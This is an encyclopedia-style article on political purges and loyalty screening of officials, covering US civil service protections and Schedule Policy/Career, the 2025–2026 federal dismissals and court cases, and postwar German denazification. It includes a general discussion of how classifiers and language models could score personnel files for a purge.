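# AI-assisted loyalty screening and mass purges of civil servants and officers

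## What a political purge is and what it takes to carry one out

A political purge is the removal of many officials because of their presumed loyalties rather than their individual performance or proven misconduct. The Allied powers purged the German civil service after 1945, and the Turkish government purged its ministries, courts and armed forces after the failed coup of July 2016. Whoever carries out a purge must first work out whom to remove. Loyalty screening sorts officials or applicants by their presumed attachment to a leader, party or programme. For most of its history, people did this by hand, with questionnaires, informers and card files. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now read personnel records, messages and social media posts in bulk, so it could take over part of the work.

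Scholars disagree about how severely victims must be treated for it to count as a purge. According to Matthews, in *Political purges and their importance for dictators*, some scholars require jail or death, while others also count dismissals and demotions. Matthews prefers to treat a purge as two decisions. The ruler first chooses between demotion, which leaves the target in some lower office, and expulsion, which cuts every tie to the regime. If the target is expelled, the ruler then chooses between clemency and punishment, such as exile, prison or execution. A purged tax inspector or schoolteacher may well lose only the post, so a definition that required violence would leave out many of the people whom mass purges reach.

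Much of this research concerns a ruler's immediate rivals. Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, found that dictators are more likely to purge first-generation elites, who have power and connections of their own. Removing thousands of clerks and captains is different because the ruler has never met them. Pablo Montagnes and Stephane Wolton, in their formal model *Mass Purges* (2019), treat such removals as a way to motivate and screen many subordinates at once. In the model, it is clear which officials will be removed in a mild purge, while good performance does not guarantee safety in a violent one. More violence always makes officials in the model work harder, but it does not always leave the ruler with better officials.

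### Removals that are not purges

A dismissal for cause rests on what one named person did, and it follows a procedure. The standard account for the United States is *What is Due Process in Federal Civil Service Employment?* (2015), a report by the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal. According to the Government Publishing Office's summary, the Constitution requires that the employee be able to learn the charges, present a defence and appeal to an impartial adjudicator.

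In a budget layoff, people lose their jobs because their positions are abolished. Security vetting against espionage is meant to identify people whom a foreign power has recruited or could coerce. A clerk with hidden debts and an undeclared foreign contact is a risk even if the clerk strongly supports the government.

A new president who replaces political appointees is not carrying out a purge, because appointees take their posts on the understanding that they may have to leave at any time. Career officials are civil servants whom the state hires on merit to serve under successive governments. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, compared the two groups by linking US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 to voter registrations. Appointees held about 0.24% of posts. About 80% of them were Democrats under Presidents Clinton and Obama, and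 about 30% under Presidents Bush and Trump. Among career officials, the president's party made almost no difference to the share of Democrats or Republicans. A president who set out to produce the same swing among career officials as among appointees would be carrying out a purge.

### A hard case: savings that fall on one camp

If a government cuts staff to save money and most of those who lose their jobs support the opposition, that imbalance alone does not show that the cuts were a purge. Democrats were the largest group among US civil servants, according to an earlier version of a study by Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2021), so random dismissals would also have removed more Democrats than Republicans.

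The US federal civilian workforce shrank by 9% in 2025. The cuts look much more political when sorted by agency than by state or grade. In Government Executive's *The tail wagging the dog* (2026), Donald Kettl, a scholar of public administration, found no overall evidence of political targeting by state, except around Washington. The largest percentage cuts came in the lower grades, whose holders have little say over policy. Among agencies, Baehler's *Safeguarding the US Federal Government Workforce* lists losses of 92% at the foreign aid agency USAID and 51% at the Council on Environmental Quality, against 6% at the Department of Veterans Affairs and 1% at Homeland Security. But a government that dislikes foreign aid will cut the aid agency regardless of who works there. A better test of a purge is whether a given employee would have kept the job if the people making the cuts had considered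 that employee loyal.

The layoffs that US agencies began on October 10, 2025, during a government shutdown, are hard to classify even with this test. President Trump said they would be "Democrat-oriented", and the White House budget office had told agencies to consider layoffs in programmes that had lost their funding and were "not consistent with the President's priorities". US law permits layoffs for reasons such as lack of work, shortage of funds or reorganisation, and it ranks employees for retention by factors that include tenure, military service and performance, but not party. Judge Susan Illston halted the layoffs in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Enjoining Shutdown-Related Reductions in Force* (2025). She found that the unions challenging them were likely to win, in part because partisan motivation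 of this kind "exemplifies arbitrary and capricious agency action". Congress then barred layoffs through January in the law that reopened the government, and Illston blocked further ones at the State Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Shutdown Layoffs Paused Again by California Judge*.

The layoffs were a borderline case, but probably not a purge. Every employee of the housing department's fair housing office in San Francisco received a notice, and a devoted Republican there would have received one too. This suggests a reprisal against a party through the programmes it favours, with harm to the staff as a side effect. Trump, however, treated the programme as a proxy for its staff's politics when he predicted that the people laid off were "gonna be Democrats". Other dismissals that year were purges. Baehler records the removal of dozens of Justice Department lawyers who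 had worked on the criminal cases against Trump, and the firing of 12 FBI agents for "a lack of impartiality" after internal reviews had found no misconduct. These people were singled out as individuals because of what their past work seemed to reveal about their allegiance.

### Why career officials have job protection

Under the spoils system in the nineteenth-century United States, the winning party gave government jobs to its supporters. By the 1880s political connections decided most federal appointments, and the federal workforce had nearly doubled, from 51,000 in 1871 to 100,000 in 1881. The Pendleton Act of 1883 began the move to a merit system. It required applicants for the posts it covered to take competitive exams, and it barred superiors from firing employees in those posts for refusing to do political work.

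The Office of Personnel Management stresses in *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026) that the Act gave little security beyond that. Employees otherwise served at will, so a superior could dismiss them without stating a cause, and they could not appeal to an independent body. The reformers chose this deliberately because they thought a politician who could not give the vacancy to a supporter would have little reason to create one.

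Examinations stop a party from filling offices with its own people, but they don't protect the people already there from political pressure. Ronald Johnson and Gary Libecap, in *The Political Conflict over Control of Federal Employees*, describe how members of Congress demanded partisan work from merit employees under threat of dismissal. Politicians also pressed presidents to return merit posts to the spoils system. Job tenure was introduced to limit this pressure. In 1912 Congress limited removals to "such cause as will promote the efficiency of" the service and required written notice of the reasons, though not a hearing. Veterans gained a right of appeal in 1944, and in 1978 Congress combined the various appeals into one system under the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB).

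The democratic argument against too much job protection is that if officials who dislike an election's winner can stall the winner's policies, and nobody can remove them, the vote decides less than voters had reason to expect. The Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, makes this argument. It says a president must delegate authority to thousands of career officials, across hundreds of thousands of statutory provisions, and cannot check how each of them uses it. The agency calls the existing limits on removal from policy-influencing posts "harmful overcorrections", and its rule lets the government make such posts at-will by moving them into a new category, Schedule Policy/Career.

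The argument also has a constitutional form, which gained support in June 2026 when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Court overruled the precedent that had shielded the heads of some independent commissions from removal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Court notably cited no exception for civil service protections in its opinion.

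Some evidence supports the worry about unwilling officials. Spenkuch and colleagues compared the same procurement officers in years when their own party held the White House and in years when it did not. Political mismatch raised cost overruns by about 1% of a contract's initial value, or 6% of the average overrun, and surveys of federal staff suggested that lower morale was the reason. This cost is real but modest, and better management might recover some of it without firing anyone. The democratic argument justifies removing an official who refuses to carry out a lawful policy, but not one who merely belongs to the other party. Under at-will employment, the superior doesn't have to show which kind of official was dismissed.

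### The ruler's problem

A ruler with full legal power to dismiss still cannot see loyalty. Officials who know that their jobs depend on it will profess it, so the professions carry little information. (Preference falsification is the term for publicly expressing views one does not hold because of social or political pressure.)

A dictator has more to fear from an able subordinate, and *Dictators and Their Viziers*, by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, explains why. Gehlbach, a political scientist who builds on the paper, calls it the first model of the loyalty-competence trade-off in autocracies. In the model, a dictator hires a vizier, or chief adviser, and chooses how able that person is. Enemies of uncertain strength may try to buy the vizier's help, and the vizier changes sides whenever it is to the vizier's advantage. An able vizier is better at judging how strong the enemies are,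 and so when to betray the dictator.

Suppose half of all plots would succeed with the vizier's help, the other half would fail anyway, and the penalty for joining a failed plot is death. An able vizier can tell the plots apart, so he joins only the ones that will succeed and runs no risk. A dull vizier can't, and turns down every offer because each carries an even chance of death. The dictator therefore gives up competence to get loyalty, and weak dictators give up the most because they have most to fear from plots. One of the model's authors called it a "toy model" in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), useful for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise forecasts.

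Later theory gives other reasons why rulers prefer loyalty to competence. In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, Zakharov (2016) argues that subordinates with good prospects under the next ruler have less reason to defend the present one. In a more recent model by Egorov and Sonin, repression reduces the threat to the ruler but gives the ruler more to lose. The ruler then values loyalty more and competence less, and bad decisions and repression reinforce each other.

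All of these models concern subordinates who could help bring the ruler down, which a tax inspector can't do. Career officials are dangerous because they can delay, leak or refuse, though skill matters there too, since whoever knows a procedure best is best placed to stall it. In the vizier model, the same person is loyal when treason looks risky and disloyal when it looks safe. If most officials are like that, even a complete file can't show who will defect, because that depends on circumstances that haven't yet arisen. Screening of any kind can work only to the extent that loyalty is a stable trait that leaves traces.

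### The working parts of a purge

Carrying out a purge requires the power to remove people, criteria for disloyalty, information about who meets them, a decision in each case, a way to survive review, and replacements for the people removed. These requirements depend on one another. For instance, vague criteria require more information, and careless decisions give a court more to overturn.

The shutdown layoffs had most of these parts, whether or not they count as a purge. Agencies drew their power to dismiss people from the layoff rules and used the president's priorities as their criterion. The information they needed was a list of who worked in which programme. Decisions went wrong at once. The Department of Health and Human Services sent about 1,760 notices instead of the intended 982, and blamed "data discrepancies and processing errors". A court intervened within three weeks. Agencies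 did not need to replace anyone, because the posts themselves were to be abolished.

In Turkey, the criterion for disloyalty and the information used to identify who met it were nearly the same. The authorities treated use of ByLock, an encrypted messaging app, as proof of membership in the Gülen movement, the religious network they blamed for the coup attempt.

### What a classifier and a language model do with a file

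AI most directly affects the information and decisions that a purge requires. A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories. Its developers give it labelled examples, such as the files of officials whom investigators judged loyal or disloyal, and it learns which combinations of features go with each label. It then gives each new file a score, and somebody chooses the score above which a person counts as suspect. Because the program learns from the investigators' labels, it will repeat their judgements on people they never met, even if those judgements were wrong or vindictive.

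Classifiers that predict political affiliation are already on the market. Fifteen US states do not record voters' party, so L2, the data company that supplied Spenkuch and colleagues, estimates it from participation in primaries, demographics, consumer data and other sources. The company claims its estimates are at least 85% accurate. The researchers used L2's records to assign a party label to nearly two million federal employees, about two thirds of those in their data. They did this for scholarship, using personnel files that they and journalists had obtained through freedom of information requests. A party label does not measure loyalty, since plenty of officials carry out policies they voted against.

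A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on text that can classify and summarise documents at scale. A user gives it a message or personnel file and an instruction in ordinary language, such as to say whether the writer is hostile to the minister and quote the passage that shows it. The user doesn't need to provide labelled files. The model generates its answer piece by piece, with each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. The user can change the criterion in a minute by rewriting a sentence. However, the model can misclassify a joke as a threat and generate a fluent justification for the mistake.

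Such tools might make purges faster, wider and harder to challenge. Greater speed is the most plausible effect, at least where reading the files took most of the time, but a government would still need the legal power to dismiss people and would still have to train their replacements. If reading an extra file costs almost nothing, a government can also screen people on whom no investigator would have spent an afternoon. Officials may find a dismissal harder to challenge if it rests on a score that nobody in the agency can explain, or on a written reason that sounds better founded than it is. But the software can also leave written evidence of the criteria used, such as an instruction to look for supporters of the opposition. A judge who obtained that instruction could read it as Illston read the budget office's memorandum.

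## Stripping job protection: the United States, 2020 to 2026

A US agency must follow chapter 75 of title 5 of the US Code to dismiss a career official for misconduct. The dismissal must promote the efficiency of the service, a standard set in 1912. The agency must give written notice, normally 30 days ahead, and the employee can hire a lawyer and reply before the agency decides. A dismissed employee can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), and then to the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit. Chapter 43 sets out a similar procedure for poor performance.

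Each of these steps makes a purge harder. The agency has to give a written reason, the employee can contest it, and someone outside the agency weighs both sides. A separate statute forbids certain reasons, including political affiliation and having reported fraud. The Office of Special Counsel, a federal agency, investigates complaints that an agency has violated this statute.

New employees mostly lack these rights until they have served a qualifying period. Congress also excluded posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character", as the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) explains. The president or the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) decides which posts fit that phrase. Earlier presidents read it more narrowly. According to the *Amended Complaint* (2026) of the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower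 support group, the phrase covers only political appointees, who numbered about 4,000 in a workforce of 2.3 million at the start of 2025. Schedule F and its successor, Schedule Policy/Career, both depend on applying it to career officials as well.

### From Schedule F to the order of June 2026

President Trump created Schedule F by executive order in October 2020. The order told agencies to identify career posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating" character, so that the government could move them into Schedule F, where they would lose removal protection. Few agencies had submitted lists when President Biden revoked the order in 2021. In 2024 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued a rule that let anyone moved into such a category against their will appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB).

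On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump reinstated the 2020 order through Executive Order 14171 and renamed the category. OPM replaced the 2024 rule with a final rule in February 2026, which ended the right to appeal against reclassification and removed the affected posts from chapter 43 as well as chapter 75. The new rule also moved responsibility for choosing the posts from OPM to the president.

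That last change may matter a good deal in court, because a list the president signs may be harder to challenge than the same list from OPM. Judges can set aside an agency's decision if the agency has not justified it properly, and the federal appeals court in Washington once overturned an OPM reclassification on that ground. But the president is not an agency under the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows this kind of review. The Congressional Research Service expects that judges could still review what agencies do to carry out the list.

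Trump signed the list on June 3, 2026, as Executive Order 14410. The reclassification took effect that day, but agencies had seven days to notify the affected officials, so some must have lost their protection before they knew. *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (Kupor, 2026), from OPM's director, gave agencies the codes for processing the change and a sample termination notice.

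An agency can now suspend, demote or dismiss these officials without the notice, the reply or the MSPB appeal. Layoff rules still apply to them, and OPM has told agencies not to use the schedule to get around them. But an agency dismissing an individual doesn't have to prove cause to anyone, so an outsider may never learn how it picked the person, whether from a colleague's tip or from an AI system that scanned the office's emails.

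### Which posts the order covers

The order covers about 8,000 employees in more than 4,800 positions, far fewer than the 50,000 the administration first estimated. According to Kupor, 97% of the positions are at or above GS-15, the top grade of the main federal pay scale. The order roughly triples the number of people a president can dismiss without showing cause, though the employees it covers are less than half of one percent of the workforce.

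The law professor Bednar (2026), in *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career*, built a dataset from the order's 229-page appendix. The Departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Treasury and Commerce had the most positions on the list, much as their size would suggest. But the Office of Management and Budget, the White House's budget office, listed 137 positions in a workforce of 518, while the Department of Agriculture listed 81 in over 74,000. Several people can hold the same position, so the budget office may have moved well over a quarter of its staff. It also accounts for most of the GS-13 and GS-14 employees on the list.

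Most of the titles are managerial, with words such as "supervisory" and "director", and many of those managers handle procurement, personnel and budgets. The list also includes many lawyers and human resources staff. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention listed epidemiologists, physicians and health scientists, and Bednar could not tell from the appendix what policy work, if any, they do. A title on the list does not mean everyone with that title has moved. The Justice Department alone employs more than 10,000 attorneys, more than the whole order covers.

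Bednar suspects that the government began with senior managers because stripping their job protection is the easiest to defend in court, and that it will add others if it wins. He concedes that it may instead have decided to cover fewer posts. The February rule is in place, and the president can add posts with another order.

### What happens to a whistleblower's complaint

The phrase that removes a post from chapter 75 also removes it from the statute that bars personnel actions taken for certain reasons, including retaliation against whistleblowers. A reclassified budget officer who reports fraud and then loses the job can no longer rely on the Office of Special Counsel to investigate under that statute.

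In its place, Trump's order bans the same practices for Schedule Policy/Career employees and tells each agency to write and enforce its own policy against them. Kupor (2026), in *Initial Implementing Guidance for Schedule Policy/Career Final Rule*, gave agencies 30 days from the rule's effective date to do this and supplied a template. Some agencies may enforce their policies honestly, but the budget officer would be complaining to the same agency that made the dismissal. If the agency's head wanted the officer gone, it is hard to see who inside would overrule the decision.

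### The arguments for and against the schedule

OPM makes the democratic argument that an elected president needs responsive officials. It also describes misconduct, poor performance and "policy resistance" as longstanding problems in the civil service, and says the removal procedures are too cumbersome for managers to deal with them. It points out that Congress exempted policy-influencing posts in 1978. The text of that exemption refers to the character of a position and doesn't mention political appointees, which helps the government's case.

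The complaint that poor performers are hard to remove does not explain the order well, because it would apply at every grade, and the order covers hardly anyone below GS-15. Policy resistance is a better reason for choosing senior people. A procurement director can stall a programme about as well as a policy adviser can, so the large number of internal managers is not by itself evidence of bad faith. But it makes the order harder to defend legally, because the statute refers to determining, making or advocating policy, and running a personnel office is not obviously any of those.

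The administration answers the charge of politicisation by saying that its own rules forbid it. Agencies may not demand a pledge of personal or political loyalty to the president, must fill the posts on merit, and may not discriminate by political affiliation. But officials must "faithfully implement administration policies to the best of their ability". A superior who mistakes an objection for resistance, or pretends to, can dismiss the objector without outside review, so the ban on political discrimination depends mostly on superiors' good faith.

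Critics doubt that good faith, and the Government Accountability Project's complaint cites statements to support them. Before he became vice president, JD Vance said he would advise Trump to fire every midlevel bureaucrat and "replace them with our people". Russell Vought, who now runs the Office of Management and Budget, said in 2024 that he wanted bureaucrats to be "traumatically affected". These remarks are good evidence of what the two politicians wanted from the civil service, but weaker evidence about the 8,000 people on the list, whom the order selects by post, not by name.

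The complaint's main legal argument is historical. President Eisenhower created a separate schedule for political appointees in 1953, and the Civil Service Commission said at the time that it wanted a clear line between career jobs and those that change hands with an administration. The plaintiffs argue that Congress borrowed the phrase in 1978 to mark that line, and that a president cannot now use it to move career jobs across the line. They also argue that tenure is property under the Fifth Amendment, so the government owed these officials notice and a hearing before taking it away.

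Three main lawsuits make these arguments. The National Treasury Employees Union sued on the day Trump reinstated the schedule and updated its complaint on June 17, 2026, according to Mealey's *Federal Worker Union Amends Day 1 EO Complaint* (2026). The Government Accountability Project and an association of federal retirees followed a week later. Both cases are in Washington. In Maryland, a coalition including Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility and the American Federation of Government Employees combined its suits against the rule in March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unions Re-up Suit Against Trump Rule for Federal Worker Firings* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the schedule itself by early December 2026. Bednar expects the constitutional claims to do better in the lower courts than in the Supreme Court.

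### The mass removals of 2025

Nobody lost a job through Schedule Policy/Career in 2025, because no positions had been moved into it yet. The federal workforce shrank by 9% that year, or roughly 200,000 people, through methods that already existed.

The government started with employees on probation, who had not yet earned full rights of notice and appeal. It fired about 25,000 of them soon after Trump took office, according to Law360's *25K Workers 'Out Of Luck'*. Agencies sent them form letters from OPM that blamed their performance. Judge William Alsup ordered reinstatement in March 2025. The Supreme Court suspended his order the next month, but thousands had already returned to work by then or did so later. In September 2025, Alsup ruled that OPM had broken the law by telling agencies to fire people over fabricated performance problems, and he ordered agencies to correct the personnel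 files. The government appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case in August 2026.

In the deferred resignation offer that became known as the "Fork in the Road," the government invited employees across the civil service to resign voluntarily and stay on the payroll until the end of September 2025. Unions sued, arguing that the government was promising money Congress had not approved and that employees had to decide without reliable information. A judge dismissed the suit for lack of jurisdiction and standing, and an appeal is pending.

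Layoffs were the third route. Judge Illston, who later stopped the shutdown layoffs, blocked a wider set of layoff plans in May 2025, but the Supreme Court lifted that block in July. According to the American Federation of Government Employees (AFGE), a union, most of the layoffs that agencies had paused never went ahead. A September 2026 settlement ended the shutdown case and requires agencies to remove from their shutdown plans any language allowing layoffs during a funding lapse.

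Even if none of the 25,000 probationary employees had returned to work, they would account for only about an eighth of the year's fall in staff. If most of the paused layoffs never happened, a large part of the fall probably came from resignations, retirements and posts that agencies left empty.

Loyalty played no visible part in choosing which probationary employees to fire. The layoffs targeted offices and programmes, though Trump himself added a partisan element during the shutdown. Deferred resignation is harder to judge because employees chose for themselves whether to leave. Vought had said he wanted officials not to want to go to work, and those who disliked the new government presumably had more reason to take the offer. If so, the offer had some of the effect of a purge without anyone screening the staff. However, the party mix of career officials stayed steady under earlier presidents,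 which suggests that few left because they disliked the president.

One of the layoff cases also shows how evidence about how staff are selected for layoffs can disappear. Judge Illston ruled in September 2026 that the Department of Homeland Security had acted unlawfully when it took over staffing decisions at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) and directed a plan to cut its staff by about half. Officials had deleted messages about the cuts on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. She penalised the government and said she would assume that the deleted messages were unfavourable to its case.

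### Dismissals that cite only the Constitution

The government has also dismissed officials by citing Article II of the Constitution, which vests "the executive Power" in the president. Under this theory, that power includes removing subordinates and overrides any statute that limits it, so the government can dismiss them without cause, notice or a chance to reply. At the Justice Department alone, hundreds of people have been dismissed this way since January 2025, according to Government Executive's *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case* (2026). They include prosecutors from the cases over the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol and employees who had worked on investigations of the president.

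These removals look much more like a purge than the mass firings do. The department could find the people it wanted to remove in its own records of who had worked on which case, so it needed no sophisticated screening.

Maurene Comey's dismissal fits the pattern, though the criterion was apparently family. She is the daughter of James Comey, the former FBI director and a longtime opponent of Trump, and had been a federal prosecutor in New York for nearly ten years, with excellent reviews. In May 2025 the activist Laura Loomer publicly demanded that the Justice Department fire her. On July 16, a day after her office asked her to lead a major corruption case, she received an email that ended her employment immediately and cited Article II as the only specific ground. Loomer then took credit, according to the complaint as summarised in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Comey v. United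 States Department of Justice*.

Other Article II cases show selection by loyalty less clearly. The Justice Department fired two immigration judges, Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, without notice in February 2025. Ricketts (2026), writing in *Quick Take* for a group that supports Justice Department staff, says the evidence shows that officials had mistaken them for probationary employees. Mary Comans, FEMA's chief financial officer, received a memorandum that cited Article II and contained no accusation against her, but the Department of Homeland Security announced that it had fired her over "egregious payments for luxury NYC hotels for migrants". If that was the reason, the government could have charged her with misconduct under the ordinary law, and she could have answered the charge.

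### How the MSPB stopped being a check

An official would ordinarily appeal such a dismissal to the MSPB. Trump removed members of the board in 2025, and by that July it no longer had the quorum it needs to decide cases. It had two members again by March 2026, when it ruled on Jackler and Jaroch. An administrative law judge had overturned both firings. The board reversed that decision and held that it had no jurisdiction where an agency dismisses an inferior officer under Article II, at least if the officer has more than "limited duties and no policymaking".

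An inferior officer is someone who exercises significant legal authority under the supervision of a more senior official, such as a department head. Immigration judges and federal prosecutors are common examples. Ordinary employees rank below them and make up nearly all of the civil service. The board's ruling gave agencies a reason to apply the officer label to as many people as possible.

The board that hears employees' appeals then lost what was left of its independence. On June 30, 2026, the day after deciding *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of Cathy Harris, a former MSPB chair whom Trump had fired. That left in place a ruling that Congress may not restrict the president's power to remove the board's members. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) notes that the board has since stopped describing itself as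 independent, and that the administration has moved the attorneys who draft its decisions into Schedule Policy/Career, which strips them of their own job protection.

A new rule on "suitability" gives OPM another way to bypass the board. OPM can declare a current employee unsuitable, order the removal and hear the appeal itself. Unions sued over the rule in August 2026.

Federal employees have difficulty getting into an ordinary court because the law generally sends them to the MSPB first. In Comans's case, the government told the board that the board had no jurisdiction over an Article II firing, then told a court that her case belonged before the board. Judge Michael Nachmanoff rejected this change of position because the statute sends dismissals under the civil service law to the board, and the government had said hers was not one. Judge Jesse Furman let Comey's case go ahead on the same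 ground in April 2026.

The argument works only while the government relies on Article II alone. Employees have also argued that they should be free to skip a board that no longer works as Congress intended. An appeals court accepted a version of that argument in 2025, but the Supreme Court reversed the ruling in May 2026 because neither side had raised the point. Two justices added that they would have rejected the argument anyway.

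### What the courts have decided since *Slaughter*

*Slaughter* concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission and did not directly address inferior officers or civil servants, but Jones Day (2026), a law firm, read it as allowing arguments that the president can remove them too. The main precedent against this is *United States v. Perkins*, from 1886. The Navy had tried to discharge a cadet engineer to save money, although the statute required a failed examination or a court-martial. The Supreme Court held that when Congress lets a department head appoint an inferior officer, it can also limit that officer's removal.

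The government argues that *Perkins* protects only officers with limited duties and no say over policy or administration. It takes that wording from a single line in *Seila Law*, a later Supreme Court decision about the head of a consumer protection agency. Nachmanoff rejected this reading in July 2026, in the first civil service ruling to address *Slaughter*. Furman did the same on October 26 in *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (Furman, 2026). He ruled for Comey on the main claims without a trial and found that her removal "indisputably violated" the civil service law.

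The government has also lost in an appeals court. Congress had given an advisory board the final say over who runs Voice of America, the state-funded broadcaster, and officials tried to fire the broadcaster's director without asking the board. In November, the appeals court held that the statute was consistent with Article II, in an opinion by Pillard (2026), *Abramowitz v. Lake*. In early December, another judge let a challenge by a different fired immigration judge proceed (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge*).

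These rulings are weak evidence of what the Supreme Court will do. Furman and Nachmanoff both stressed that lower courts must follow *Perkins* until the justices overrule it, which they are free to do. Jackler and Jaroch's case may be the most likely to bring the question to them. The full Federal Circuit agreed in June to hear it without the usual three-judge panel, which courts very rarely do, and has set argument for December 10, 2026.

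The officials won, but they have not got their old jobs back. Comans got a hearing at which she can clear her name, but no immediate return to her post or to FEMA's payroll. The judge declared Comey's firing unlawful and reinstated her on paper, but awarded back pay only until December 20, 2025, inferring that she had accepted other work by then. Her claim that the firing violated the First Amendment is still open. By the time of the ruling, she had been out of the prosecutor's office for fifteen months, so the firing had succeeded in removing her despite being unlawful.

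If the Supreme Court does overrule *Perkins*, job protection will depend heavily on who counts as an officer. Comans supervised about 450 people and administered a budget of roughly $45 billion, but Nachmanoff doubted that she was one, since much of her work was internal management. Baker and colleagues think she probably was, because FEMA's regulations let her approve certain disaster costs. Two officials with the same rank and title could then have different protection, depending on which powers their agencies had given them.

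## Mass vetting by rank, file and questionnaire: Germany, Iraq and Eastern Europe

At first, no court or appeals board could stop the occupiers of Germany in 1945 or of Iraq in 2003 from dismissing officials. They still had to decide whom to dismiss, so they needed a rule for what counted as serving the old regime, one that a clerk could apply to a stranger's papers. The new democracies of Eastern Europe needed such a rule too after 1989, but they had to defend theirs before constitutional courts.

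### Germany: a questionnaire and a date

Denazification was the Allied programme to rid German public life of Nazis, and its main tool was a questionnaire, the *Fragebogen*. American and British civilians wrote the first version in 1944, with 78 questions. The US version of May 1945 had 131 (Dack, 2023, *Everyday Denazification in Postwar Germany*). Anyone who wanted to take or keep an influential job, including most civil service posts, had to complete one. In the longest section of the original form, respondents had to detail any membership in the Nazi Party, its paramilitary forces (the SA and SS) and 29 other organisations. Staff checked the answers against captured party and government records, and a false answer could bring the respondent before a military tribunal.

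Respondents could also attach a résumé, letters and sworn statements, and they sent in millions of pages. Allied staff had to translate, authenticate and evaluate all of it. More than 20 million people completed at least one of the occupiers' political questionnaires, and offices under American supervision processed 16 million forms.

The Americans then reduced much of this to the date a person had joined the party. Their July 1945 directive classed members who had joined before May 1, 1937 as active Nazis, whom officers had to remove, and left later joiners to the officers' discretion. An earlier Allied directive had set the cutoff at January 1, 1933, so the change added four years' worth of new members to the mandatory removals. The date was presumably a proxy for motive, since late joiners were more likely to have joined for their careers.

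By the end of May 1946 US officers had reached findings in about 1.5 million cases, according to the US military government's own *Denazification (Cumulative Review)* (OMGUS, 1948). They found that removal was mandatory in 16% of the cases, that there was no evidence of Nazi activity in half, and that there was evidence of activity against the Nazis in 0.4%. By January 1947 the authorities in the American zone had removed 292,089 people from public office and private business and barred another 126,218 from such posts.

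### The tribunals and their backlog

In March 1946 the Americans handed the vetting to German tribunals under US supervision. AICGS (2011), a research institute on modern Germany, attributes this to an immense backlog and to complaints that dismissals were impairing the administration. The legal basis was the Law for Liberation from National Socialism and Militarism (*Gesetz zur Befreiung von Nationalsozialismus und Militarismus*), printed in German and English in the Bayerisches Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt (1946). Every German over 18 in the US zone had to submit a shorter registration form, and about 13 million people did. Tribunals sorted those they tried into five groups: major offenders, offenders, lesser offenders, followers and exonerated persons.

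The law was a compromise between classifying people by rank and membership and judging them individually. Under Article 2, party membership was not decisive by itself, and a person could rebut it with other evidence. But an appendix listed Nazi organisations and ranks, and anyone in its top two classes was presumed to be a major offender or an offender until they proved otherwise. Prosecutors had to bring the listed charge regardless of the evidence, and the tribunal then examined what the person had done.

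Everyone chargeable under the law lost any job above ordinary labour until a tribunal ruled. Ordinary party members therefore pressed their local tribunals for quick trials, while serious offenders, who expected heavy penalties, kept quiet. Regulations required the tribunals to take the serious cases first, but they mostly gave in to the pressure and tried ordinary members first. In March 1947 OMGUS calculated that at the current rate the trials would take another eight and a half years.

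The authorities cut the backlog mainly by dropping cases. An amnesty in August 1946 covered less incriminated people born after January 1, 1919, and another that Christmas exempted about 1.2 million poor or disabled people from trial. Amendments in October 1947 and March 1948 let prosecutors charge most people according to the evidence and settle nominal members' cases in writing. By the target completion date in May 1948, most of the zone's cases were closed, but about 32,000 heavily incriminated people were still awaiting trial. They benefited from the delay because, as Dack describes, amnesty and reintegration had by then replaced the purge.

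By August 1949 the denazification law had applied to 3.6 million people in the American zone. The authorities had amnestied 2.5 million of them, and tribunals had handled 950,126 cases, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Analysis of Denazification Categories in the Western Occupation Zones (1949-1950)*. About 2.5% of those closely examined fell into the two most serious categories.

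### Comparing the rule with the hearing

Some people went through both systems, which allows a rough comparison. By March 1947 the German authorities had dealt with 42,942 people whom American officers had earlier marked for mandatory removal. They placed 3% in the top two groups, 16% among the lesser offenders and 62% among the followers. Most of the rest were amnestied, exonerated or not chargeable. Most people whom prosecutors charged as offenders also ended up in a lower group. Of roughly 59,400 such people, tribunals placed about 4,300 in the offender group or the one above it, and half among the followers.

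OMGUS attributes much of the gap to the "categorical approach", but the rule may not have been wrong about most people. Membership was certainly weak evidence in some professions. From 1939 a regulation required every judge and prosecutor to belong to the party or one of its branches (Godau-Schüttke 2001, *Von der Entnazifizierung zur Renazifizierung der Justiz in Westdeutschland*). The few who stayed out were seldom opponents of the regime. Many had been too old to join, had belonged to a masonic lodge or had taken no interest.

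But the hearings were unreliable too. Friends and neighbours supplied sworn statements of good character so freely that Germans called them *Persilscheine*, after the washing powder Persil. It was also hard to find untainted people to judge the cases because so many lawyers and officials had had contact with the Nazis, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Preparing for Denazification Hearings [Spruchkammerverfahren] in Nuremberg (February 1, 1947)*. For a time, courts in the British zone could hire one incriminated lawyer for every exonerated one. The American figures do not show how much of the gap came from a crude rule and how much from lenient tribunals.

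### The return of the dismissed officials

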